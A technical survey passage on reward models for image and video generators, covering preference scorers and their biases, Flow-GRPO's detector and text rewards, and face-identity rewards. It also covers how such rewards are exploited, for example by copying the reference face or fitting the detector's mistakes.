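A vision-language model can also give its assessment as text. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) introduced UnifiedReward, a 7-billion-parameter model that assesses both images and videos. It takes about one second to answer directly, or three with a short explanation. A follow-up, *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), trained the model to reason at length before answering, which made its assessments more reliable even when it later answered without written reasoning. UnifiedReward 2.0 was trained on both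 comparisons and ratings of single images, and it gives its assessment as a single number.

*RewardDance* (2025) uses the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the word "yes" as the reward. The scorer therefore needs no separate output network and keeps predicting words, as it did in its original training. Enlarging the scorer from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters improved both the reward signal and the images from generators trained on it, as did giving the scorer task instructions and reference examples and letting it reason.

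### One score for people who disagree

A standard preference model gives each image the same score for every user. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) tested pairs of images on which users had made opposite choices. A shared score can't do better than chance on such pairs, because any ranking that matches one user's choice contradicts another's. A model that also received a profile of the user predicted 61.4% of the choices correctly for users in its training data, but only 55.2% for new users.

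Modeling an individual user's preferences requires data that identify who made each choice. Pick-a-Pic includes user identifiers, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used them to fit and test a separate reward for each of the 631 users with the most comparisons.

*TASTE* (2026) argues that a shared score is a sensible starting point, at least for graphic design. Five designers ranked images from four generators for each prompt. If the designers were split into factions, the majority might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles were rarer than in random rankings, and *TASTE* concludes that there were no factions. However, the test would miss two factions with exactly opposite rankings, because the larger one would win every comparison and no cycles would appear.

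*TASTE* recommends soft labels, which preserve disagreement among raters. If four of five designers prefer image A, the training target is 0.8, and the loss is lowest when image A scores ln 4, or about 1.4 points, higher than the other image. With a target of 1, the loss would keep pushing the scores further apart.

The score also combines different qualities. ImageReward's annotators were told to put fidelity and harmlessness above prompt alignment in most cases, so a realistic image could beat one that matched the prompt better but had a deformed hand. Under HPSv3's guideline, raters must consider qualities such as detail, artistry and aesthetics, not only the match with the text. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a single overall score gives no information about individual qualities such as colour or sharpness.

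Two scorers can also reward opposite styles. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of models that fill in missing parts of images, found that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, detailed and vivid pictures, while PickScore favors dim, simple and muted ones. Combining several scorers gave more balanced results.

### Whose taste the scorers learn

HPSv3's developers selected their raters for agreement with experts. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs, and each candidate rater had to agree with them on at least 16 of 20 pairs from this set. Nine to 19 raters then judged each pair, and for most of the new data the developers trained only on pairs with a confidence above 95%. This filter removes careless answers along with the pairs on which people's tastes differ most. Almost 89% of the raters were between 18 and 40 years old, which the paper presents as an advantage because such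 raters know current fashion trends.

Raters also pass on preferences that have little to do with image quality. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) gave scorers pictures of people with an empty caption, so the prompt could not affect the result. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 gave higher scores to more attractive faces, and human raters showed the same bias. The scorers' bias probably came from preference training, because CLIP, the starting point for several of them, did not show it. ImageReward was less affected, perhaps because its instructions placed less weight on personal taste. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that race and gender also predict scores, and that optimising images for these scores can change the apparent race or gender of the people in them even when the prompt specifies neither.

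### Prompts for dark, plain or ugly images

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether preference models follow requests for images such as a blurred photograph, clashing colours or a frightened face. They took 300 ordinary image captions and had a language model add two to four qualities that usually count as bad under rating guidelines, such as poor lighting or low detail. Generators made one image from each original caption and one from each altered prompt. The preference models then had to pick the image that better matched the altered prompt. A large vision-language model supplied the correct answers, and its ratings agreed closely with human ones.

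HPSv3 chose correctly only 38% of the time, worse than guessing. HPSv2.1 reached 57%, ImageReward 76% and PickScore 85%. BLIP, the network ImageReward started from, reached 97% without any preference training, so the prompts were not too hard to understand. PickScore may have done well partly because it gives higher scores to dim and muted pictures, and the correct answer was nearly always the less polished image.

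A second test changed only the emotion on a face. Guo and colleagues generated happy faces, edited them to look angry, fearful or sad, and compared the scores of the two versions under a prompt that asked for the negative emotion. HPSv3 gave the higher score to the face that matched the prompt in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95%.

The bias also affected scores for real photographs and paintings. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or similar effects and compared each with a clean generated image of the same content. HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average, even though the prompt asked for the effect. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, which would have placed them tenth of 12 on HPSv3's August 2025 ranking of image generators.

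Generators trained on such scores can inherit the bias. DanceFlux, a version of Flux trained with HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores, often drew neutral or happy faces when the prompt asked for a negative emotion. In about 64% of cases, its image for an altered prompt matched that prompt no better than its image for the original caption did. The effect depends on the scorer, however. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore did not become significantly less likely to follow the altered prompts.

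Of these qualities, Guo and colleagues count only low clarity as a possible technical flaw, and even blur can convey motion or mood, which weakens the objection that most of them are flaws. They accept that an average preference exists and that the scorers do what their developers intended. The case for a product pleasing the majority by default is strong when a prompt doesn't mention style, but weak when the user has asked for something else. A model can also follow such requests without making ordinary images worse. On the original captions, images from Google's Nano Banana averaged about 12.1 on HPSv3, close to the standard Flux model's 12.2. With the altered prompts, Nano Banana's average fell to 2.7, as the requests required, while DanceFlux's fell only from 13.9 to 12.8.

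## Rewarding prompt alignment by automatic checks: Flow-GRPO

A program can check whether an image meets some of a prompt's requirements without human ratings. An object detector can count the clocks in a picture that should show four, and text-recognition software can compare the lettering on a sign with the words the user wanted. In 2025, Liu and colleagues developed Flow-GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model, using both checks as rewards.

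### What the program checks

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) introduced the benchmark behind the object checks. It has 553 short prompts, such as "a photo of a dog right of a tie", made by filling templates with 80 everyday objects, 11 colours, the numbers two to four and four positions. A detector finds and outlines the objects in each image. To check a position, the program compares the centres of the two objects. To check a colour, it cuts the object out, places it on a grey background and uses CLIP to choose among the colour names. An image counts as correct only if it passes every check. In 2023 these verdicts matched human judgements 83% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 88% of the time.

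If every image in a group fails, a score of 0 or 1 leaves GRPO with nothing to compare. Flow-GRPO's rewards give partial credit, which reduces this problem. For counting, the reward is:

reward = 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested

If the prompt asks for four objects and the image shows three, the reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. An image with five objects also scores 0.75, and one with eight scores 0.

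For colour and position, an image earns part of the reward if it has the right number of objects, and the rest if the colour or position is also right. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, worked out the exact values from the released code. For a position prompt, an image with both objects wrongly arranged scores 0.75, and one missing an object scores 1/3. A group of images with no correct arrangement can therefore teach the model to draw both objects, but not where to put them.

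The text reward uses the edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another:

reward = max(1 − edit distance / length of the requested text, 0)

If the sign should read "HELLO" and the image shows "HELO", one insertion corrects it. The requested text has five characters, so the reward is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps the reward from going negative when the image contains a lot of extra text. For example, "HELLOHELLOHELLO" is ten edits away from "HELLO", so the formula would otherwise give 1 − 10/5 = −1.

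### Adding random choices to a deterministic sampler

The deterministic ODE sampler produces different images from different starting noise, but its steps involve no random choices that training could make more or less likely. The policy gradient also needs step probabilities, which take a lot of computation to obtain for a deterministic sampler.

Flow-GRPO therefore adds fresh noise at every step. Here t is the noise level, which falls from 1 to 0 during generation, and a step of size Δt leads to the next level, s = t − Δt. From x_t and the predicted velocity v, the sampler can estimate the clean image, x̂0 = x_t − t·v, and the noise, n̂ = x_t + (1 − t)·v. The two kinds of step are then:

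ODE: x_s = (1 − s)·x̂0 + s·n̂

SDE: x_s = (1 − s)·x̂0 + (s − g²Δt/(2t))·n̂ + g·√Δt·z

Here z is fresh Gaussian noise and g = a·√(t/(1 − t)), where developers choose the constant a. Fresh noise alone would spread the images out, so the SDE also removes more of the estimated noise, which moves each image towards more probable ones. Liu and colleagues prove that with infinitely small steps the two effects cancel exactly, leaving the distribution of images at each noise level unchanged. Each SDE step is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of g·√Δt, so the policy gradient applies as it does in DDPO.

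Real samplers take much larger steps, so the cancellation is incomplete. Wang and Yu (2025) calculated the error in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*. With a = 0.7 and a step from t = 0.5 to 0.4, the SDE gives n̂ a weight of 0.351 and z a weight of 0.221. The variances of independent noises add, so the total noise level is √(0.351² + 0.221²), or about 0.415, instead of the scheduled 0.4. If the sampler takes ten equal steps, a noise level of about 0.08 remains after the last one, when it should be zero. The finished images look grainy, and the reward model scores them with this noise.

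Wang and Yu's alternative, Flow-CPS, keeps the total exact:

x_s = (1 − s)·x̂0 + s·cos(ηπ/2)·n̂ + s·sin(ηπ/2)·z

The squares of the sine and cosine add up to 1, so the total noise is s for any η between 0 and 1. At the last step, s is 0 and no noise remains.

### The update, and training with ten steps

Once Flow-GRPO has the group-relative advantages, it maximises the average of this expression over all images and steps:

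min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·D_KL

Here A is the image's advantage, and r is the same probability ratio as in DDPO. The first part stops growing once r rises above 1 + ε when A is positive, or falls below 1 − ε when A is negative. For a flow-matching model, the KL term becomes a weighted squared difference between the velocities that the new and original models predict.

Clipping has since proved unreliable in Flow-GRPO. In their 2026 survey of GRPO methods, Liu and colleagues credit a later method, GRPO-Guard, with the first systematic diagnosis of this failure.

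Generating images takes most of the compute in training. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium normally uses 40 steps, but Flow-GRPO trains on images made in ten and returns to 40 only for the final model. This made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. Cutting to five steps brought no consistent further gain. Ten-step images have blurred details and shifted colours, but GRPO only compares images within a group, all of which have these defects, and a detector can still count blurred clocks. This argument is weaker for scorers of beauty or preference, because Wang and Yu found that noise in the images can distort the scores and rankings.

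### Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

Liu and colleagues trained separate models to improve GenEval checks, text accuracy and PickScore. The GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%, above the 84% scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Among the GenEval checks, position improved most, from 24% to 99%. Counting rose from 50% to 95%, and giving two objects their correct colours rose from 52% to 86%. Text accuracy rose from 59% to 92%, and the average PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.31.

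The text figure averages partial credit, so it does not mean that 92% of the signs were right. A 20-character text with one wrong letter scores 0.95. Zhang and Liu tested the released text model on 200 new prompts and accepted only exact matches. The share of correct images rose from 19% to 64%, and from 10% to 51% for texts of 17 or more characters.

Liu and colleagues looked for side effects by running the models on DrawBench, a collection of varied prompts, and applying scorers, most of which were not used in training. One scorer, DeQA, is a vision-language model that rates distortions such as damaged textures. The table gives results with and without the KL penalty.

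| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | LAION aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
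| Text accuracy | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |

With the penalty, quality held up well in these runs. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) reports a later rerun of Flow-GRPO that reached a higher text accuracy, 95.8%. However, the model scored only 3.46 on DeQA and 0.69 on ImageReward on DrawBench, both well below the original model's values in the table.

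### Better odds or new abilities

A model that improves from 63% to 95% may have learned to draw new things, or it may succeed more often at things it could already draw. To distinguish the two, Zhang and Liu generated 32 images per prompt with the original model and measured the share of prompts for which at least one image was correct. Their scoring rule was stricter than GenEval's, which usually accepts extra objects, and it lowered the scores to 51% before training and 91% after.

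For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, the original model produced a correct image for 347 of 353 prompts within 32 attempts. One image from the trained model did as well as the best of four to ten from the original. A user could get most of the benefit of training by generating eight images with the original model and using the detector to pick the best.

On position prompts, by contrast, the original model placed the objects correctly in only 16% of images, and even with 128 attempts per prompt it solved only 89% of the prompts. The trained model placed them correctly in 94% of images. For "a dog right of a tie", the original usually drew a dog wearing a tie. On the 31 position prompts that the original never solved in 32 attempts, the trained model was right 93% of the time. None of these prompts was in the training set, so the ability must have carried over from others,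 much as the DDPO model learned to put a dolphin on a bike by training with dogs and bears. Zhang and Liu suggest that this worked because so many position prompts fail for the same reason: the words "left" and "right" have little effect on how the original model arranges objects.

### GenEval and text rendering in 2026

A score of 95% on GenEval was outstanding in early 2025, but the benchmark no longer distinguishes between good models. *RAISE* (2026) reached 94% without training, by repeatedly revising the prompt and image during generation. The text test also leaves little room for improvement, since Flow-CPS reached 97.5%.

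The detector is also less accurate on newer generators. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgements of images from eight models. The automatic score was within 3 points of the human score for Stable Diffusion 2.1, but for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image it was 75.4%, compared with a human score of 93.1%. With more detailed versions of the prompts, people accepted 96.7% of Gemini's images. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that the GenEval program had rejected and judged 190 of them correct.

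Flow-GRPO's model scores almost 20 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash Image when the detector checks the images, but given these findings, human judges would probably see a much smaller difference, if any. Flow-GRPO used the detector's results as its training reward, so its model could have learned to draw objects that the detector recognises.

GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues' successor to GenEval, has 800 prompts that combine up to ten requirements, including counts up to seven and verbs such as "chasing". Human judges found that the best of eight models met 85.3% of individual requirements but met every requirement in only 35.8% of prompts. The models had the most trouble with counting, positions and verbs.

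### The KL penalty and the noise level

In the runs with GenEval and text rewards, removing the KL penalty left the task score about the same but lowered image quality. The largest drop in the table above is in DeQA, from 4.07 to 2.77 after GenEval training. With PickScore as the reward, removing the penalty hardly changed the quality scores, possibly because they measure much the same thing as PickScore. But the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. The quality scores could not reflect this loss of variety because each is computed from a single image.

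With a well-chosen penalty, Flow-GRPO reached about the same reward as without one but took longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty does more than early stopping would, because it led to a model with both a high reward and good images, and the run without it never did. They set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering and to 0.01 for PickScore.

Wang and Yu's results partly agree. They found the penalty necessary for GenEval, reporting that training deteriorated or collapsed without it under both samplers. The final scores show a smaller effect, at 0.95 without the penalty and 0.97 with it for Flow-GRPO, and 0.94 and 0.97 for Flow-CPS. They needed a much weaker penalty, β = 0.001. For text and preference rewards, they omitted the penalty because it slowed training, and still reached high scores. But they did not run the DrawBench quality tests, and they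 admit that the preference-trained images often contain too much detail. Their results confirm Liu and colleagues' finding that a high reward is possible without the penalty, but do not show how much omitting it affected image quality.

The noise level a determines how widely the SDE explores. In tests by Liu and colleagues, text accuracy rose slowly at a = 0.1 and fastest at 0.7, with no further gain at 1.0. Higher noise levels ruined the images, so they all scored zero and training failed. Wang and Yu also got the best results at 0.7 and poor ones at 0.1, for both samplers. The agreement on 0.7 is partly a coincidence, because the same value of a adds different amounts of noise in the two formulas. For the step from t = 0.5 to 0.4, a = 0.7 gives the fresh noise a weight of 0.221 in the SDE and 0.356 in Flow-CPS.

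The cleaner sampler, Flow-CPS, helped most with rewards that depend on appearance. On Flux.1-dev, training raised PickScore from 22.06 to 23.90 with Flow-GRPO's sampler and to 24.25 with Flow-CPS. On GenEval, Flow-CPS learned faster but ended with about the same score. Flow-CPS also uses a simplified formula for the step probability, but when Wang and Yu tried this formula with the SDE, it did not change the final result.

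### What a detector or text reader leaves unscored

A picture can pass every GenEval check and still have a blank background, flat lighting and no detail. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *GDRO* when they trained Flux.1-dev with Flow-GRPO as a baseline for their own method. With the GenEval reward, the images became almost flat drawings. With the text reward, the lettering grew until it dominated the picture. For a prompt about a map, it became a giant banner and the map disappeared.

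They then showed 21 people sets of four images for the same text prompt: one from the original model, one from their own method, and two from Flow-GRPO at different stages of training. Participants chose the original model's image as the best in quality 33% of the time, compared with 18% for the Flow-GRPO model with a text score of 0.87 and 8% for the one with a score of 0.95. Participants mostly rated the three trained models as tied on text accuracy. The rise from 0.87 to 0.95 therefore brought little improvement in spelling that people would notice. Large, upright letters are easier for the text reader, and one image with correct but slanted lettering scored only 0.50. *DenseGRPO* (2026) also reports occasional losses of image quality with the GenEval reward.

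Detectors also make mistakes. GenEval's detector can merge overlapping objects of the same type, and it is less accurate on clip art. *Echo-4o* (2025) found that it often rejects a correct picture of a green hotdog because it associates hotdogs with other colours. Training can teach a model to fit such mistakes. For "a purple bear", Stable Diffusion draws a purple toy, which a person might well accept, but the detector labels it "teddy bear" and marks it as wrong. The Flow-GRPO model with a KL penalty kept drawing toys and scored zero on this prompt. The model without the penalty switched to a purple animal and passed every time, but all its pictures had the same pale background.

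The rewards also don't measure variety, and the KL penalty only partly preserves it. Zhang and Liu used distances between embeddings to measure how much eight images for the same prompt differed. Even with the penalty, the average distance fell from 0.36 to 0.24 after GenEval training. Some of this drop is harmless, because wrong images differ in more ways than correct ones. But for position prompts, where the drop was largest, the model drew the two objects apart on a plain background in nearly the same composition each time.

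### Training on the benchmark's own templates

Liu and colleagues generated their training prompts with GenEval's scripts and removed any that matched a test prompt, including those that only reversed the order of the objects. The 50,000 prompts still share the test's wording and 80 objects, and the same detector supplies both the reward and the final score. Zhang and Liu found 33,199 different prompts among the 50,000, of which only about 160 involve counting.

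To test how well the training generalizes, Liu and colleagues trained a model on 60 of the objects and tested it on the other 20. Its GenEval score on the unfamiliar objects rose from 64% to 90%. It also learned to count beyond its training range of two to four objects, but less reliably, with accuracy on prompts for five or six objects rising from 13% to 48%.

They also tested the main model on T2I-CompBench++, which has different objects and relations. Scores rose for skills covered in training, from 0.285 to 0.545 for positions in the plane and from 0.593 to 0.675 for number. Scores for other skills hardly changed, falling from 0.734 to 0.724 for texture, which GenEval prompts never mention, and rising from 0.315 to 0.320 for non-spatial relations.

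Zhang and Liu found a larger gap between familiar and unfamiliar objects in a smaller experiment. They trained only on position prompts, again with 60 objects. After 78,000 images, accuracy had risen from 17% to 53% for pairs of familiar objects, but only to 40% for pairs of unfamiliar ones. Another 17,000 images changed little. Accuracy was no different for exact prompts that had appeared in training, so the model had not memorised prompts, but its accuracy did depend on whether it had been trained on the objects. This was a single run with far less training than the released model had, and more training might close the gap.

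## Rewarding identity consistency: face-matching scores

Some users want a picture of a particular person, pet or object in a new scene. They supply a reference image and a prompt such as "The man is skateboarding on the street", and the generator has to show that same man on a skateboard. Researchers call this subject-driven generation, or identity-preserving generation when the subject is a person.

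The reward now depends on the finished image x0, the prompt c and the reference image. A scorer that doesn't take the reference image as input can't measure whether the generated person matches it. *Disentangling to Re-couple* (2026) reports that using such a scorer, ImageReward, as the reward in GRPO improved image quality slightly but sharply reduced similarity to the subject.

### Comparing two faces

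A detection network finds the face in each image and crops it. A recognition network, such as FaceNet or ArcFace, then turns each crop into an embedding, usually of several hundred numbers. Its training gives photographs of the same person similar embeddings and photographs of different people dissimilar ones. With e for the generated face and f for the reference face, the reward is their cosine similarity:

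R = (e · f) / (‖e‖ × ‖f‖)

Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, with (2, 1, 2) for the reference face and (2, 2, 1) for the generated face. Multiplying the entries pairwise and adding the results gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Each vector has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so dividing by the product of the lengths gives a similarity of 8/9, or about 0.89. A generated face with the embedding (2, −2, −1) would score 0 against the same reference.

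The formula is undefined when the detector finds no face, so developers must either choose a score for such an image or leave it out. In a group of four images, three might have faces that score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, while the fourth has no face. If the fourth image counts as 0, the GRPO advantages are about 0.99, 0.55, 0.11 and −1.65, and the update mostly trains the generator to show a face. If the developers leave it out, the other three get 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and nothing discourages missing faces. A score of 0 also penalizes a correct picture of someone seen from behind. With direct backpropagation, an image without a detected face provides no identity gradient, because there is no face crop to differentiate through.

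Recognition networks also have trouble with drawings and paintings. *When Few Steps Are Enough* (2026) calls ArcFace similarity an imperfect measure of identity, especially under strong stylisation.

### ID-Aligner: a face reward for single portraits

In *ID-Aligner*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) presented what they believe was the first use of reward feedback for this task. They started from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, each with IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets the generator take a face as input. They trained only the add-on's weights, using ReFL rather than a policy gradient.

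Chen and colleagues combined face similarity with two other rewards. One was a version of ImageReward that they trained further on their own preference data. The other measured whether the body looked natural. To train this second reward, they estimated the poses of people in real photographs, twisted the poses at random, and generated distorted bodies from them as bad examples. In the sample pictures, the face reward alone improved the likeness but left deformed hands, which the added rewards corrected.

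The test used about 20 portraits and prompts describing actions, styles, clothing and surroundings. Face similarity rose from 0.739 to 0.800 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.512 to 0.619 on SDXL. Agreement with the prompt, measured by CLIP, fell from 22.0 to 20.6 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 24.5 to 23.7 on SDXL. Chen and colleagues consider some loss inevitable when training concentrates on identity.

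InstantID, a competing method, had a much higher face similarity score on SDXL, at 0.783. But when the prompt asked for a person holding a glass of wine, it produced only a close-up portrait. Ten people compared four methods on 50 sets of images. They ranked InstantID first for likeness and ID-Aligner second. They ranked ID-Aligner first for image quality and second for matching the prompt.

### Copying the reference

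The easiest way to get a perfect similarity score is to reproduce the reference photograph, with the same pose, expression and lighting. *AnyPhoto* (2026) points out that such a copy gets the highest score even when the prompt implies a different expression or viewpoint. Other measures of identity have the same problem. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025) tests whether a generated image can be matched to the right individual, and images that reuse large parts of the reference get almost perfect scores.

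Reinforcement learning is not the only cause of copying. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *WithAnyone*, trace it to a shortage of datasets with several photographs of each person. Without such datasets, most developers train the generator to reconstruct the same photograph it receives as the reference, so an exact copy is the correct output.

*AnyPhoto* measures copying by comparing each generated face with both the reference and a target, which is a second real photograph of the same person that fits the prompt. A generated face much closer to the reference than to the target is probably a copy.

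*Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar idea into the reward for a model that turns a photograph into a video. The training data included real videos of the people. The reward compares each generated face with the faces in all frames of the real video and averages the similarities. Suppose the real video shows a face from the front, in profile and laughing. An exact copy of the frontal view might score 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, an average of 0.70. A face that resembles all three views might score 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7, and would earn a higher reward with an average of 0.75.

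They also added a KL penalty and backpropagated through the last four denoising steps. They decided against GRPO because videos made from the same photograph and prompt differ too little for comparisons within a group to be useful. Face similarity rose by 20% to 46% on three video models, with no loss on general measures of video quality. However, the test measured similarity to the input photograph, and copying raises that score.

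*MoCha* (2026), a system that replaces a character in a video, uses a simpler safeguard. It combines the ArcFace reward with a penalty for pixel differences between the generated video and a real target video, which discourages pasting in the reference image. This only works where developers have a target video.

### Balancing identity against the prompt

The clearest measurements of the conflict come from work on objects and animals. In *From Competition to Synergy*, Huang, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained UNO, a version of Flux.1-dev that accepts reference images, using GRPO with groups of 12 images. Face recognition doesn't work for these subjects, so they computed the identity reward by cutting the subject out of its background and comparing embeddings from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. They used HPSv3 as the prompt reward.

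They standardised each reward within the group to get two advantages, A_id and A_prompt, and at first simply added them. The table shows the results on DreamBench, a set of 30 subjects with several prompts each. DINO measures similarity to the reference, and CLIP-T measures agreement with the prompt.

| Training | DINO | CLIP-T | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original UNO) | 0.760 | 0.304 | 7.87 |
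| Supervised, same data | 0.762 | 0.307 | 7.43 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 0.861 | 0.235 | 4.12 |
| GRPO, prompt weighted 1.5 times | 0.801 | 0.298 | 7.56 |
| Full method | 0.812 | 0.301 | 8.32 |
| Full method without the interaction term | 0.795 | 0.295 | 7.95 |
| Full method with fixed weights | 0.811 | 0.278 | 7.23 |

With equal weights, the HPSv3 score fell by almost half even though it made up half of the reward. The generator had learned to reproduce the subject and ignore the prompt. Giving the prompt more weight prevented the collapse but removed more than half of the identity gain.

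Huang and colleagues blame images that do well on one reward and badly on the other. In 300 training groups, they found such a conflict in 50.2% of images. This only weakly supports their explanation, since two unrelated scores would also conflict about half the time. Still, simply summing the rewards can favor an image that disregards the prompt. If an image has A_id = 1.5 and A_prompt = −1, its weighted average is 0.25, so training makes it more likely.

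Their first remedy is an interaction term:

A = w_id·A_id + w_prompt·A_prompt + 0.5·tanh(A_id × A_prompt)

Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. When both advantages are negative, the last term changes sign so that it still lowers the total. With weights of 0.5, the image above now gets 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.20 and becomes less likely. An image with an advantage of 1 on both rewards gets 1.38 instead of 1.

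The other remedy changes the weights during generation. Early steps settle the composition and late steps the detail, so the prompt's weight falls from 0.7 to 0.3, with identity making up the rest. Both scores still come from the finished image, but each step receives a different mixture of them. Reversing the schedule lowered DINO to 0.613 and HPSv3 to 5.58, both far below the original model's scores. Letting the prompt's weight fall to zero also lowered HPSv3, to 6.39.

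The full method improved identity without the collapse, but the evidence that it follows prompts better is weaker. HPSv3 was the training reward and also measures beauty, while CLIP-T, which was not used in this training, fell slightly from 0.304 to 0.301. Eight annotators compared 200 pairs of images from the full method and the original UNO. They preferred the full method for identity in 54% of pairs and the original in 21%, with ties in the rest. They preferred the full method for prompt following in 50% of pairs and the original in 22%, but that question also covered visual quality. Training took about 80 hours on eight A100 processors, compared with three hours for the supervised version.

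The choice of identity scorer also mattered. On 200 images rated by three people, the DINOv2 score for the cut-out subject had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human ratings, compared with 0.65 for DINO similarity without the cut-out and 0.48 for CLIP similarity. Google's vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.68. Using it as the reward for both goals produced a model that scored 0.803 on DINO and 8.17 on HPSv3. Huang and colleagues suspect that vision-language models overlook small differences in texture and colour.

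### Matching several faces to several people

When a prompt specifies two people, the generator may leave one out, give one person's hair to the other, or draw two similar faces that each blend both people's features. A face reward must therefore match each generated face to the right reference.

*UMO* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) matches generated faces to reference people with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one assignment. Suppose the references are Anna and Ben. The left face in the picture has a similarity of 0.7 to Anna and 0.6 to Ben, and the right face has 0.6 to Anna and 0.1 to Ben. Both faces are more similar to Anna, but only one can be matched to her. Matching the left face to Anna and the right to Ben gives a total of 0.8, while matching the left to Ben and the right to Anna gives 1.2, so the algorithm chooses the second matching.

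The reward then adds the similarities of matched pairs, subtracts those of all other pairs, and divides by the total number of pairs. Here that gives (1.2 − 0.8)/4 = 0.1. Two clear likenesses, each with a similarity of 0.7 to the right person and 0.1 to the wrong one, would get a reward of 0.3, while two blended faces with a similarity of 0.5 to both people would get 0.

Cheng and colleagues used a version of ReFL to train UNO and another generator, OmniGen2, and tested both on XVerseBench, a benchmark that includes scenes with several subjects. The benchmark's face similarity score, given here on a scale up to 100, rose from 31.8 to 69.1 for UNO and from 40.8 to 71.6 for OmniGen2. They also measured confusion by comparing the similarity of each reference's best-matching face with that of its second-best match. A larger separation means less confusion. If the two similarities are 0.7 and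 0.35, the separation is 1 − 0.35/0.7, or 50%.

| Training of UNO | Face similarity | Separation between faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 61.1 |
| Supervised, same data | 33.9 | 62.9 |
| Face reward without matching | 65.2 | 65.3 |
| Face reward with matching | 69.1 | 78.1 |

A face reward without matching produced most of the gain in likeness, and adding the matching produced most of the gain in separation. On a second benchmark, OmniContext, OmniGen2's combined score for prompt following and subject consistency barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.16, though a gain in one could have offset a loss in the other. In a user study, people ranked the trained models above the originals for identity, prompt following and beauty. Cheng and colleagues say that adding more people remains difficult because the original generators become much worse at using references as the number of references grows.

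*MultiCrafter* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines matching with an online policy gradient. Its reward is a weighted sum of CLIP agreement with the prompt, HPSv2 and matched identity. For objects, one network locates each one, another cuts it out, and DINOv2 compares it with its reference. The matching prevents a single face from counting for two people. But the identity reward doesn't penalize similarity between mismatched pairs, so two blended faces would still receive some reward.

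In their experiments with two people, reinforcement learning improved identity only slightly. An earlier supervised stage trained the generator to match each reference to the right region of the picture. This training, together with new data, raised face similarity from 0.147 to 0.498, and a larger add-on network raised it to 0.515. Reinforcement learning then brought it to 0.528, while HPSv2 rose from 0.266 to 0.292 and CLIP agreement from 0.267 to 0.275. Supervised training can therefore achieve much more than the UMO comparison suggests, if it teaches the generator where each person belongs.

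Averaging similarity over several people can also hide one bad likeness. *ID-Crafter* (2025), which generates videos, gives equal weight to the average similarity and the lowest. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 then give a reward of (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3, while two similarities of 0.5 give 0.5.

*Identity-GRPO*, also for videos with several people, replaces the fixed face score with a reward model trained on human feedback. According to *DivRL* (2026), this model compares two samples to determine which is more consistent. A survey by Liu and colleagues reports that *Identity-GRPO* improved identity consistency by 18.9%.

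Group scenes can need an identity reward even without a reference image, because generators often give everyone nearly the same face. In *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), rewarding a version of Flux for different faces within each image raised its score for unique faces from 45.8 to 78.6. But the share of images with the right number of people fell from 73.6% to 66.2%, perhaps because fewer people are easier to tell apart. With added rewards for variety between images, the correct number of people and human preference, and with harder prompts introduced gradually, the score for unique faces reached 89.7 and the share with the right number of people reached 83.5%.

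## Rewarding safety: classifiers of harmful images and measures of fairness

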